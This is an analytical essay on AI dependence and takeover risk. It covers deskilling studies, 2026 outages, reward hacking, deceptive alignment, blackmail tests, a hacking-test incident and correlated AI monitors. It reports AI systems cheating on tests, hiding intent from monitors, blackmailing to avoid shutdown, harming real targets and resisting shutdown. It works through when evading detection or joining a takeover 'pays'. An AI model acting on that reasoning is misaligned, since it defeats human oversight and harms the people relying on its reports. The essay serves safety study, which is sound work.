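Some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and turned off much of the automation. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This is worrying for fields like logistics and finance, where people would mostly delegate mental tasks to AI.

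The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the colon, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had recently introduced such a system. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI, some before the system arrived and some after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The 95% confidence interval for this drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher.

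AI may not have caused all of this. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the centres performed far more colonoscopies after the system arrived, and the doctors may have missed more because they were busier. The study did not randomise doctors' exposure to AI, so it can't separate the two explanations.

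Later studies have been more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
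|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI, and neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly worse after losing it than before they had it. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same, roughly as expected from chance. However, some of the less experienced doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss of skill. The AI had not helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it.

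A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors' rates of detecting growths without AI did not fall after their hospital introduced it. The doctors who were already good at finding growths kept improving, while the weaker ones did not change significantly. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result a "reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, which could hide some loss of skill.

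The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may wear off after doctors stop using AI. If so, people would perform badly at the start of a long shutdown but could regain their skills as it went on. A hospital could postpone some appointments while its doctors readjusted, but an air defence crew might not have time to readjust.

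*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. The colonoscopy studies also provide little evidence about full delegation, because the doctors still held the camera and searched the screen themselves, and so were practising throughout.

People who learn a job with AI from the beginning may never learn to do it without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment at Anthropic, programmers with an AI assistant learned less about an unfamiliar software library than those without one. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to work out how to fix them, which probably helped them learn. The experiment tested people shortly after a single task, so it doesn't show how they would compare after a year on the job. But it fits Bainbridge's concern about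 the next generation better than the colonoscopy studies do, since most of the doctors in those studies had learned to work without AI.

### The outages of November 2026

A series of computer failures in November 2026 gave some idea of the disruption caused by suddenly losing a digital system. On the 11th, a fault at Microsoft interrupted email and other office software around the world. On the 16th, a software bug delayed payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase. The next day, Apple temporarily lost several services, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence for the US government, lost an internal network that carries classified information. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes these and several smaller failures.

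The most disruptive failure hit air travel on 13 November. At about 3:30 p.m., the network of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between US airports. The government halted departures nationwide, and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. It was the first nationwide stop since January 2023 and the longest in 25 years, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026). The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but said the stop did not directly cause all of them.

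Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that L3Harris, the contractor responsible for the network, blamed two incompatible types of router. The company had recently switched one circuit from copper wire to fibre, which made the problem worse. Equipment made about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds until L3Harris blocked the two sites where the trouble appeared to start. The FAA could not simply return to its old network, because L3Harris had already moved more than 70% of it off copper, which the company called "increasingly unsupportable". Organisations often have good reasons to replace old equipment, but each replacement leaves less of the old system to return to if the new one fails.

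The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. There is also no evidence that AI directly caused any of them, and Microsoft said that AI and agents had not caused its outage.

AI tools have become good at finding security flaws, so organisations have to install repairs, called patches, quickly, before attackers can exploit the flaws. A patch installed in a hurry can break something else. In October, AI helped to uncover serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert caused some systems to "not come back up", including at the NSA. The NSA mentioned only scheduled maintenance. If Clayton is right, AI contributed indirectly to the failure of a system it did not run, because the flaws it helped to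 find forced the people maintaining that system to work faster.

Air travel can fail unusually safely because aircraft can wait on the ground, so the November stop was expensive but safe. It was also short, whereas a government that switched off a misaligned AI system would have to manage without it until a trustworthy replacement was ready, which could take months. A misaligned AI system might also try to prevent its shutdown, a problem L3Harris did not face when it blocked the routers.

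### Whether people would resist

The account of erosion of control leaves out people who object. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), philosopher Petr Jedlička makes this criticism of similar scenarios, including the gradual disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues in 2025. He argues that these scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse but none that limits it, and that they treat people as onlookers while AI takes over their work.

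Jedlička doubts this because workers have resisted new machines before. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. He thinks AI could divide societies in a similar way, between people whose livelihoods depend on it and people who have lost work or independence because of it. The second group may organise better than the Luddites did, since it could include many highly skilled professionals. If enough people believe that AI is about to take control, they could also act early and stop it, which would make the prediction false. He calls an upheaval of this kind a "social singularity".

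Jedlička doesn't claim that resisters would win. He accepts that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen what it opposed. He also expects some early choices about AI to become hard to reverse. His argument gives good reason to doubt that dependence will grow smoothly, but much less reason to think it won't happen.

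A strong enough union or a new law could make both delivery companies keep their planners. A protest against only one would mostly help the other. So it matters whether opponents of AI can put pressure on every competitor, and whether they object to the uses of AI that create dependence.

In November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in almost every local ballot on the question. Opponents complained about higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

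These votes support Jedlička's view that people will organise, but they barely affect the use of AI in essential work. A warehouse in a town that has banned data centres can still run on AI from a data centre in another state. If such bans became common enough to make computing scarce, they would slow delegation to AI everywhere, but companies would probably give up the least valuable uses first. A data centre is also easy to oppose because people can see it and it needs local permission, whereas towns don't vote on whether a bank should let an AI agent trade or an army should let AI choose targets.

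Workers have sometimes managed to limit automation in essential work. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers stopped work for three days at ports on the US East and Gulf coasts, partly over automation. Their union's new contract, which runs until 2030, rules out fully automated terminals and protects jobs when employers bring in new equipment. It covers competing employers along both coasts, so no port operator there can gain an advantage by automating fully. The delivery companies lack this kind of restraint, though the contract doesn't bind ports in other countries.

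In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter protesting against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the targeting system that the US military used in Iran in 2026. Google decided not to renew its contract, but the Pentagon turned to other suppliers, including Palantir, and the programme grew. The employees changed their own company's behaviour but could not bind its competitors. Even a law that bound every American company would leave the US military worried about what China's military was doing.

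Timing could also weaken resistance, because people tend to organise after something has hurt them, and by then many more may depend on it. The dockworkers struck while they still knew how to run the ports, but people campaigning to switch off the delivery company's AI in the fifth year would be asking its customers to give up five of every six deliveries.

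## Judging AI by results

After a few years without enough human planners, the delivery company could no longer judge most of the routes its AI systems planned, but it could still count the parcels that arrived. People who can't follow a decision can usually see some of its results, and it is sensible for them to judge by those. Developers can also train AI systems by judging the results of their decisions, and Christiano expected them to do this more as they understood the decisions less.

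But nobody sees everything that happens. People see measurements such as a delivery count, a bank balance, test results or camera footage. Outcome-based training rewards a system according to these measurements, so it rewards anything that improves them, whether or not the actual outcome improves.

### Rewarding the measurement

Write *a* for an action that a system could take, *x* for what the action really brings about, and *m* for what people measure afterwards. People want *x* to be good. Outcome-based training pushes the system towards the action with the highest value of

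E[*R*(*m*) | *a*]

where *R*(*m*) is the reward people give after seeing the measurement, and E[… | *a*] is the average over everything that could happen if the system takes action *a*. The real outcome *x* does not appear in this expression. It affects the reward only by affecting *m*, and a system may be able to change *m* without changing *x* at all, for instance by altering a record.

If training keeps adjusting a network towards actions that scored well, the network may come to behave as though it compared many options and picked the one with the highest expected reward, even if it doesn't do this calculation itself. Christiano mentioned other designs that could lead to the same behavior, such as a system that explicitly predicts the results of each option.

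He described a range of ways to get a high score dishonestly. In the mildest case, a system flatters the people who rate it. A system that writes code might predict which tests people will run and write code that misleads them. In more serious cases, a system keeps false records or tampers with the computer that people would use to investigate. In the most extreme case, AI systems disempower humanity, and people can no longer correct the score even if they want to. Each kind of cheating defeats a more thorough evaluation than the one before, and people often adopt a more thorough evaluation because they have caught a system cheating on a simpler one.

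### An honest factory plan and a dishonest one

Suppose an AI system designs factories, and the owner rewards it according to each factory's reported output. An honest plan produces a factory worth 100, with a reported output of 100. A dishonest plan leads to a reported output of 120, but with probability *d* the owner discovers the deceit and subtracts 200 from the system's reward. The expected reward for dishonesty is 120 − 200*d*, which is more than 100 whenever *d* is below 0.1. The dishonest factory's real worth, which could be 90 or nothing, doesn't affect this reward.

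The obvious fix is for the owner to raise the fine. At 2,000, the system gains from dishonesty only when *d* is below 0.01, so the larger fine will keep it honest unless it can cheat well enough to keep *d* below that level.

| Plan | Chance that the owner finds out | Expected reward, fine of 200 | Expected reward, fine of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | – | 100 | 100 |
| Careless cheating | 30% | 60 | −480 |
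| Careful cheating | 2% | 116 | 80 |
| Very careful cheating | 0.5% | 119 | 110 |

With the larger fine, careful cheating earns less than honesty, but very careful cheating still earns more. The owner fails to discover it in 199 cases out of 200, and the system then collects the full 120. The system therefore learns to be honest only if it can't cheat that carefully, and otherwise learns to avoid discovery.

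The owner could raise *d* instead, perhaps by sending engineers on surprise visits. If no dishonest plan could get *d* below 0.1, even the smaller fine would be enough. But the engineers would have to understand the factory well enough to recognise a fake. Under the second premise of the takeover argument, people lose that ability.

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Christiano gave the example of an AI system that behaves badly and breaks a server. People notice and give it a low score. Training might then produce a system that avoids such behaviour, or one that makes sure nobody ever gives it a low score. Either would avoid the penalty, and he thought it very unclear which one training would produce.

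When a listener asked why a system would keep moving on to more dangerous behaviour, Christiano replied that it probably wouldn't do so steadily. For a system aiming for a high final score, the smaller deceptions are mistakes, because people will eventually detect many of them and correct the score. People might therefore punish some bad behaviour and see it stop, without knowing whether the system had become honest or had learned what they were likely to detect. He also worried that training systems against every failure people could correct might teach them that only very big misbehaviour succeeds.

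An AI system that successfully took over could set its own reward, and nobody could correct it afterwards. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI system running a factory gets a reward of 100 for honest work, 1,000 for a successful takeover and −200 for a failed attempt. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the expected reward for trying is 1,000*p* − 200(1 − *p*), which exceeds 100 only when *p* is above 0.25. A system that cared only about reward would run the factory honestly when *p* was 5% and, with the same aims, try to take over when it was 50%. Broad deployment raises *p*, so a long record of good behaviour before it is weak evidence about what such a system would do afterwards.

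Another audience member suggested that a system could treat each score as evidence about what people want, rather than as its goal. It would then have no reason to corrupt the score, because doing so wouldn't give people what they want. Christiano was interested in methods like this, but said the result would depend on what the system assumes at the start and how it turns observations into evidence. If it wrongly assumed that the factory's owner wanted good reports for their own sake, it would still falsify them.

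### Easy and hard things to measure

Christiano raised this worry in 2019 in the first part of *What failure looks like*, which describes how much easier it is to pursue goals that people can measure quickly. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, a campaigner can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was any good. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources.

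Machine learning can try far more strategies than people can, so Christiano expected it to widen this gap. People would choose measurements to represent what they cared about, and those measurements would gradually become less reliable. He called the result a "slow-rolling catastrophe", in which people's thinking about the future has less and less influence on what happens.

Critics replied that people have always had this problem and often manage to fix it. Economists call a version of it Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. YouTube once favoured videos that attracted many clicks, which rewarded misleading titles, and in 2012 it switched to favouring videos that people spent longer watching. The example supports the critics, because the company noticed the problem and changed the measure. But its staff could see that a video didn't match its title,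 and a measure is harder to correct if nobody can tell what is wrong with the results.

Bad measures alone would not amount to a takeover, since people could still change them. Christiano later said he thought the damage would become permanent mainly through AI systems that seek power, which could stop people from changing the measures.

### A story in which every report looks good

In a 2021 story, Christiano imagined a society that keeps fixing the measures it uses to judge AI. AI systems run its factories, warehouses and shipping, and AI investment funds pay for more of them. Before long people can't judge a factory design or an investment by studying it, so they look at whether the products sell, whether their savings grow and whether their cities stay safe in war games.

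Some of the systems cheat. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a fraudulent fund, and regulators close the fund only after people have lost a lot of money. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter despite having no revenue. In one war game, drones let the enemy capture a city because they can alter the messages from the city to make everything seem fine.

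People fix each of these problems without much difficulty. They penalise an adviser whose investment later turns out to be a fraud, use the corrected figures when an audit was wrong, and check on the city by satellite. They audit the auditors and install so many cameras that tampering with one achieves nothing. The AI systems learn that an early report is only a clue to how people will judge them later, and avoid anything people would eventually discover and penalise.

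Meanwhile, most factories come to make parts for other factories, and scholars study the new machines much as biologists study organisms. People are healthier and happier by every measure they have. Some still ask AI systems to look for hidden dangers. Sceptical AI auditors always report a danger but can't demonstrate it in terms a person could follow, while less sceptical ones report none. Eventually people ignore the warnings.

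In the final stage of this scenario, the safeguards for detecting problems fail, and no report reveals it. AI systems seize the sensors and data centres, falsify the records so that they always show good results, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Training rewarded these systems for making things look good to people, and the takeover lets them do so permanently, so none of them needed a secret goal from the beginning.

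When readers questioned him, Christiano acknowledged that the story depends on the strong assumption that the AI systems' plans would look harmless even after someone had pointed out everything that might be wrong with them. If people could recognise a danger once it was explained to them, they could train AI systems to explain it, and the deception would fail.

He didn't offer the story as a forecast. Compared with what he expected, alignment in the story was somewhat harder, society handled AI more competently and the outcome was worse. He placed it at around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He also thought the change from a slightly strange world to an unrecognisable one could take three to thirty years, and set the story near the fast end. If the change took much longer, he would find it significantly less frightening, mostly because people would have more time to solve the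 problem.

### Systems that wait

The other route to takeover is deceptive alignment. A system might care about something unrelated to its task, such as its own survival or a number stored in a computer, and score well only so that training won't change this aim.

In 2022, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra worked through both routes in *Without specific countermeasures*, which follows an imaginary model called Alex. A company trains Alex on a wide range of tasks, then sets a great many copies of it to work on scientific research. Alex would learn a lot about its own situation, because the company wants it to understand people and do machine learning research. It would also learn what its reviewers look for and what they tend to miss. Cotra calls using this knowledge to earn reward "playing the training game".

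The usual remedies would make deceit less rewarding without necessarily making Alex honest. The company could hire more thoughtful reviewers, set up artificial temptations to see what Alex does, and punish any deceit it finds later. Alex would then earn more reward by behaving well in most situations, but it would still gain from deceit wherever it could tell that reviewers would miss it. Even if the company removed every such situation from training, honesty would earn only as much as doing whatever earned the most reward, so training would not favour honesty. Cotra thought that stopping an attempt to seize control and penalising Alex for it would probably make it more patient.

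Some researchers reply that honesty is a simpler strategy than constant calculation, so training might lead to it even when it scores slightly lower. Cotra didn't find this convincing. She concluded that takeover was more likely than not, but only under three assumptions: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this way of training is enough to produce them, and nobody takes more than basic precautions against it. She chose these assumptions to make the problem clear and did not claim that they were true.

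### Christiano's prediction about evidence

Christiano told the workshop in 2023 that if these were real problems, people would probably get "clear experimental evidence in advance". Since then, researchers have found plenty of evidence that AI systems cheat on measurements. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), a researcher describes AI agents that exaggerate what they have achieved. The agents' reports sometimes convinced AI reviewers that they had completed work they hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that kind of cheating. A reviewer's opinion of the work could be a surprisingly poor guide to how much the agent had done.

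*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, also provides direct evidence that penalties can teach concealment. The researchers studied a model that had learned to pass programming tests without doing the work. It often wrote down its intention to cheat in its reasoning, where a second model could spot it. The researchers then trained the model with a penalty for such reasoning, but like the factory owner, they penalised only what could be detected. After enough of this training, the model still cheated at a significant rate but left the intention out of its reasoning, which made the cheating harder to detect.

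It is less clear whether a habit of cheating spreads into other kinds of misbehaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers tested two models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. They found some other misbehaviour, but both models scored 0% for misalignment on the main test. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as stuffing a poem with the words that a scoring rule counts. In tests, one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator and resisted shutdown. The two teams used different models and examples of cheating, so the results don't show when the habit spreads.

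### The blackmail tests

The best-known examples of misaligned behaviour come from fictional dilemmas that Anthropic devised in 2025, in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point was to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". A scenario designed for that purpose can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but not how often it would try it in ordinary work.

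Outcome-based training was probably not the main cause. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They concluded that it had mostly just failed to discourage it, because nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations. When a model could act for itself, it seems to have treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in stories often do. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

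Kutasov and colleagues then tried several ways to correct the behaviour. At first the model misbehaved in 22% of tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more of these examples lowered it to about 1%. Training on conversations in which the AI advised a person about an ethical dilemma worked equally well with about 1/28 as much text, though these conversations were much less similar to the test.

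These results are encouraging, but they also show that a good test score can mislead. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the test, and Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike those dilemmas, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than later models that had not had this training. A developer who trains a model to pass a safety test can lose a way of detecting misalignment without removing much of it.

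Other attempts to teach good behaviour have carried over less well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The documents about badly behaved AI made the model worse in situations similar to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, the kind of document used in training made little difference. Kutasov and colleagues' improvements, by contrast, survived further reinforcement learning.

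### Misconduct outside the laboratory

In 2026 AI systems also misbehaved towards real people. That July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the test ran without the safeguards that normally limit hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

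UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted harmful code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

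Anthropic had found something similar in September, when it assessed four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to it. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 kept claiming that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic reran parts of the episode with increasingly strong signs that the targets were real, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, it was also more likely to admit that it might have caused harm.

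Anthropic tested new monitoring software, which checks a model's reasoning for sabotage and recklessness, on records of the incidents. The software missed the Mythos 5 case because it too was misled by the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. Whatever produced that reasoning, its effect was to lower *d*, the chance of discovery in the factory example.

However, Anthropic did not find that training had rewarded this behaviour. Its researchers saw some of the same biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it did not become more common as training went on, and they couldn't identify a single cause. They also found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. In some cases, a model tried to stop the task.

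In a simulated version of the exercise, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. But whenever they did so, they had first stated that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. The lower rate alone can't show whether the models have become less reckless or better at recognising tests, which would be less reassuring.

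### How far this is from wanting control

These systems broke rules to finish tasks, but none tried to gain lasting control over anyone. A model that attacks a company to get a piece of data has no further use for the company once it has the data. An AI system would need an aim that outlasts its task, or a task that controlling people would help it complete, to attempt a takeover.

Christiano's *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post about his return to the Alignment Research Center, describes current systems as obsessively focused on the immediate goal. He thinks they would take over only if it helped with the task at hand, and that existing systems won't do it. But he also thinks the evidence of the past few years makes it more likely that developers who penalise bad behaviour will get models that try harder to avoid the penalty. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to break into the AI company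 Hugging Face to earn reward. Christiano thinks a model that does this would need to become much more capable before it would try to take over the US government, but would not need any conceptually new ingredient.

That is a reasonable inference, because a more capable system has a better chance of success and so a higher expected reward. But the experiments don't test whether a drive to win a short exercise would develop into a drive to control how people score the system over many years. Christiano himself says it isn't clear that more of the current training would make models seek reward so consistently. He estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing safety methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

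Researchers have found even less evidence for the second route. They have planted hidden goals in models, but nobody has caught a released model pursuing a long-term goal of its own while pretending to be aligned. This should lower estimates of the risk somewhat, since an early system with such a goal would probably be clumsy and give itself away, but not very far, because a competent one would leave no such evidence. Christiano suggests that a system with ambitious goals might look more aligned than today's models, because it would do whatever it took in every test to get people to deploy it widely.

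So far, his prediction has come true for cheating and partly for concealment, but not for a desire to take over. He also predicted that striking evidence might not change much. In 2023 he said people would not give up on language models even if one threatened to murder a user's family. After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic added tests for the behaviour it had missed, strengthened its monitoring and said it supported slowing the development of the most advanced AI, but it also released new models.

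Christiano has responded by looking for an alternative to judging AI by results. The Alignment Research Center is trying to explain step by step how a neural network produces its behaviour, well enough to predict what it would do in a new situation. With such an explanation, researchers might discover, for example, that a model answers truthfully only when it classifies its situation as training, before it ever gives a false answer. Christiano gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

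## AI systems checking one another, and failing together

Until researchers can explain a neural network well enough to predict its behaviour, the main safeguard is to watch what it does. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems do most of the watching. If the AI system that runs a factory falsifies the factory's accounts, an AI auditor may notice, as may the AI systems used by the factory's bank or the police. A single misbehaving system would therefore be unlikely to get away with much. But all three systems would miss the fraud if they shared the same blind spot, and the danger to people would be much greater if all three preferred to help the factory's system.

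### Why AI would do the watching

One reason to have AI systems check one another is that there may be too many for people to supervise. In Christiano's example of 100 billion AI systems and 10 billion people, everyone alive would have to supervise ten systems, each possibly working many times faster than its supervisor. The software company whose developers doubled their output already faced a small version of this problem, and AI systems took on much of its code review.

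The same could happen in police work. If an AI agent can set up a company, take deposits and send the money abroad within a minute, a detective who opens the file the next morning is too late. The police would need a system that works as fast as the fraud.

AI developers now typically rely on one frontier AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The institute's tests of unreleased models indicate that several properties that make such monitoring work are weakening.

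*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from people. This makes them easier to monitor for now. The systems involved in the incidents of 2026 left a great deal of evidence in their reasoning and in computer logs. In one case that Rein cites, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but stopping the agent took another two and a half hours.

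### What ten monitors are worth

Suppose a monitor misses 10% of faults. A company could run ten such monitors on everything and investigate whenever any of them raises an alarm. If the monitors fail independently, meaning that one monitor's miss doesn't make the others more likely to miss the same fault, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose that one fault in twenty is of a kind that no monitor can recognise. Each monitor still misses 10% of faults overall, so testing any single monitor gives the same result as before. But at least 5% of faults now get past all ten, which is 500 million times as many as the company would expect if it assumed that the monitors failed independently.

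| Number of monitors | Faults that all miss, if independent | Faults that all miss, if one in twenty fools every monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.00% |

In the right-hand column, the second monitor is worth having, but the eight after it add almost nothing. The company would do better to spend the money on finding out what all the monitors miss.

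The 5% figure also applies only if faults happen by accident. A misaligned system that learned which kinds of misbehaviour its monitors overlook could limit itself to those, and the monitors might then miss nearly everything it did wrong.

Investigating every alarm has drawbacks too. If each monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest actions, and their mistakes are independent, ten monitors will flag about 40% of honest actions. Few companies would tolerate that. They would probably wait for several monitors to agree or make each one less sensitive, and either change would let more real faults through. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found this trade-off: monitors that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54). The monitors were best at spotting breaches of safety rules and permissions. They often missed flattery and biased reasoning, perhaps because the signs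 are spread across a conversation.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

The simplest reason AI systems might fail together is that they share a model. Only a few companies make the most capable base models, the large general models that other companies adapt for their own products, so two monitors with different names and sellers may be built on the same one. Each buyer can have good reason to choose the best model even if all of them would be safer with a mixture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with formalising this problem in 2021. They showed that a scoring method can look best to each organisation that adopts it, yet leave society worse off than less accurate judges who make their mistakes independently.

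Models from different companies also share causes of error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) lists three likely ones: training on much of the same internet text, similar training from human feedback, and similar network designs. It compared forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means their errors rise and fall exactly together. Some answers may have been in the training data, which could distort these figures.

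*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) suggests that training text in particular can give different models the same biases. Four families of language models answered the same questions about 300 writing systems, and their answers were biased in almost the same directions and by almost the same amounts. The models came from different companies and were trained with different methods, but all had learned from the web.

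The largest measurement comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, who used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice tests. For questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. In one collection, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

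Models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. Accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities. One model from Google and another from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. If this pattern holds, buying the best available monitor from each of several companies gives less protection than it appears to.

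Some of these errors may be mistakes in the answer key. A wrong key marks every model that gives the right answer as making the same error, and this affects good models most. A difficult question can also have one especially tempting wrong answer that would fool people too. So the 60% figure doesn't apply directly to monitors that look for fraud or sabotage.

However, Kim and colleagues also tested something closer to monitoring, in which one model marks other models' answers. The judging model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It often overrated models from its own company by even more.

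Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but when most of the others were wrong, they usually outvoted it.

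Choosing models that differ from one another reduces shared errors a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models from 20 providers. They measured how alike two models are by running their answers to open-ended questions through a file-compression program, which saves more space if the two sets of answers share patterns. They then picked the most varied groups of five. By majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups not picked for variety. Tieman and Markou think the gain is small partly because today's models differ so little.

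Monitors can also fail together because they read the same evidence. If three AI systems approve a payment after reading the same forged invoice, they provide no more protection against the forgery than one system would, however different the models are. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) had monitors check payments against different records and required approval from monitors that had read at least two of them. This rule was as safe as the best rule that only counted votes, and it blocked 0.9% of correct payments instead of 7.4%. Accountants have long checked payments against separate records in the same way. They can do so because a company keeps several independent records of what it owes, but there may be no independent record of whether a new factory design is safe.

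### When joining a takeover would pay

Shared blind spots keep monitors from noticing a misaligned system. Christiano also worried that the monitors might join it. He compared an AI rebellion to a human revolt or coup, in which each person's best choice depends on what everyone else will do. While people are in control, an AI system that rebels alone can expect that, in his words, "some other AI will crush me". If most of the others rebel too, it no longer faces that threat.

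Four numbers describe the choice. Let *a* be what a system gets by obeying while people stay in control, and *b* what it gets by obeying while other systems take over. A system that joins a takeover gets *s* if it succeeds and loses *f* if it fails. If the takeover succeeds with probability *p*, joining pays when

*ps* − (1 − *p*)*f* > *pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*

which is the same as

*p* > (*a* + *f*) / (*a* + *f* + *s* − *b*)

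The earlier example of a system running a factory had a reward of 100 for honest work, 1,000 for a successful takeover and −200 for a failed one. If an obedient system gets 100 whoever wins, the formula still gives 300/1,200, or 25%. But *p* now depends on how many other systems join. Suppose it is 2% if few do and 90% if most do.

| | Few others join | Most others join |
|---|---|---|
| This system obeys | 100 | 100 |
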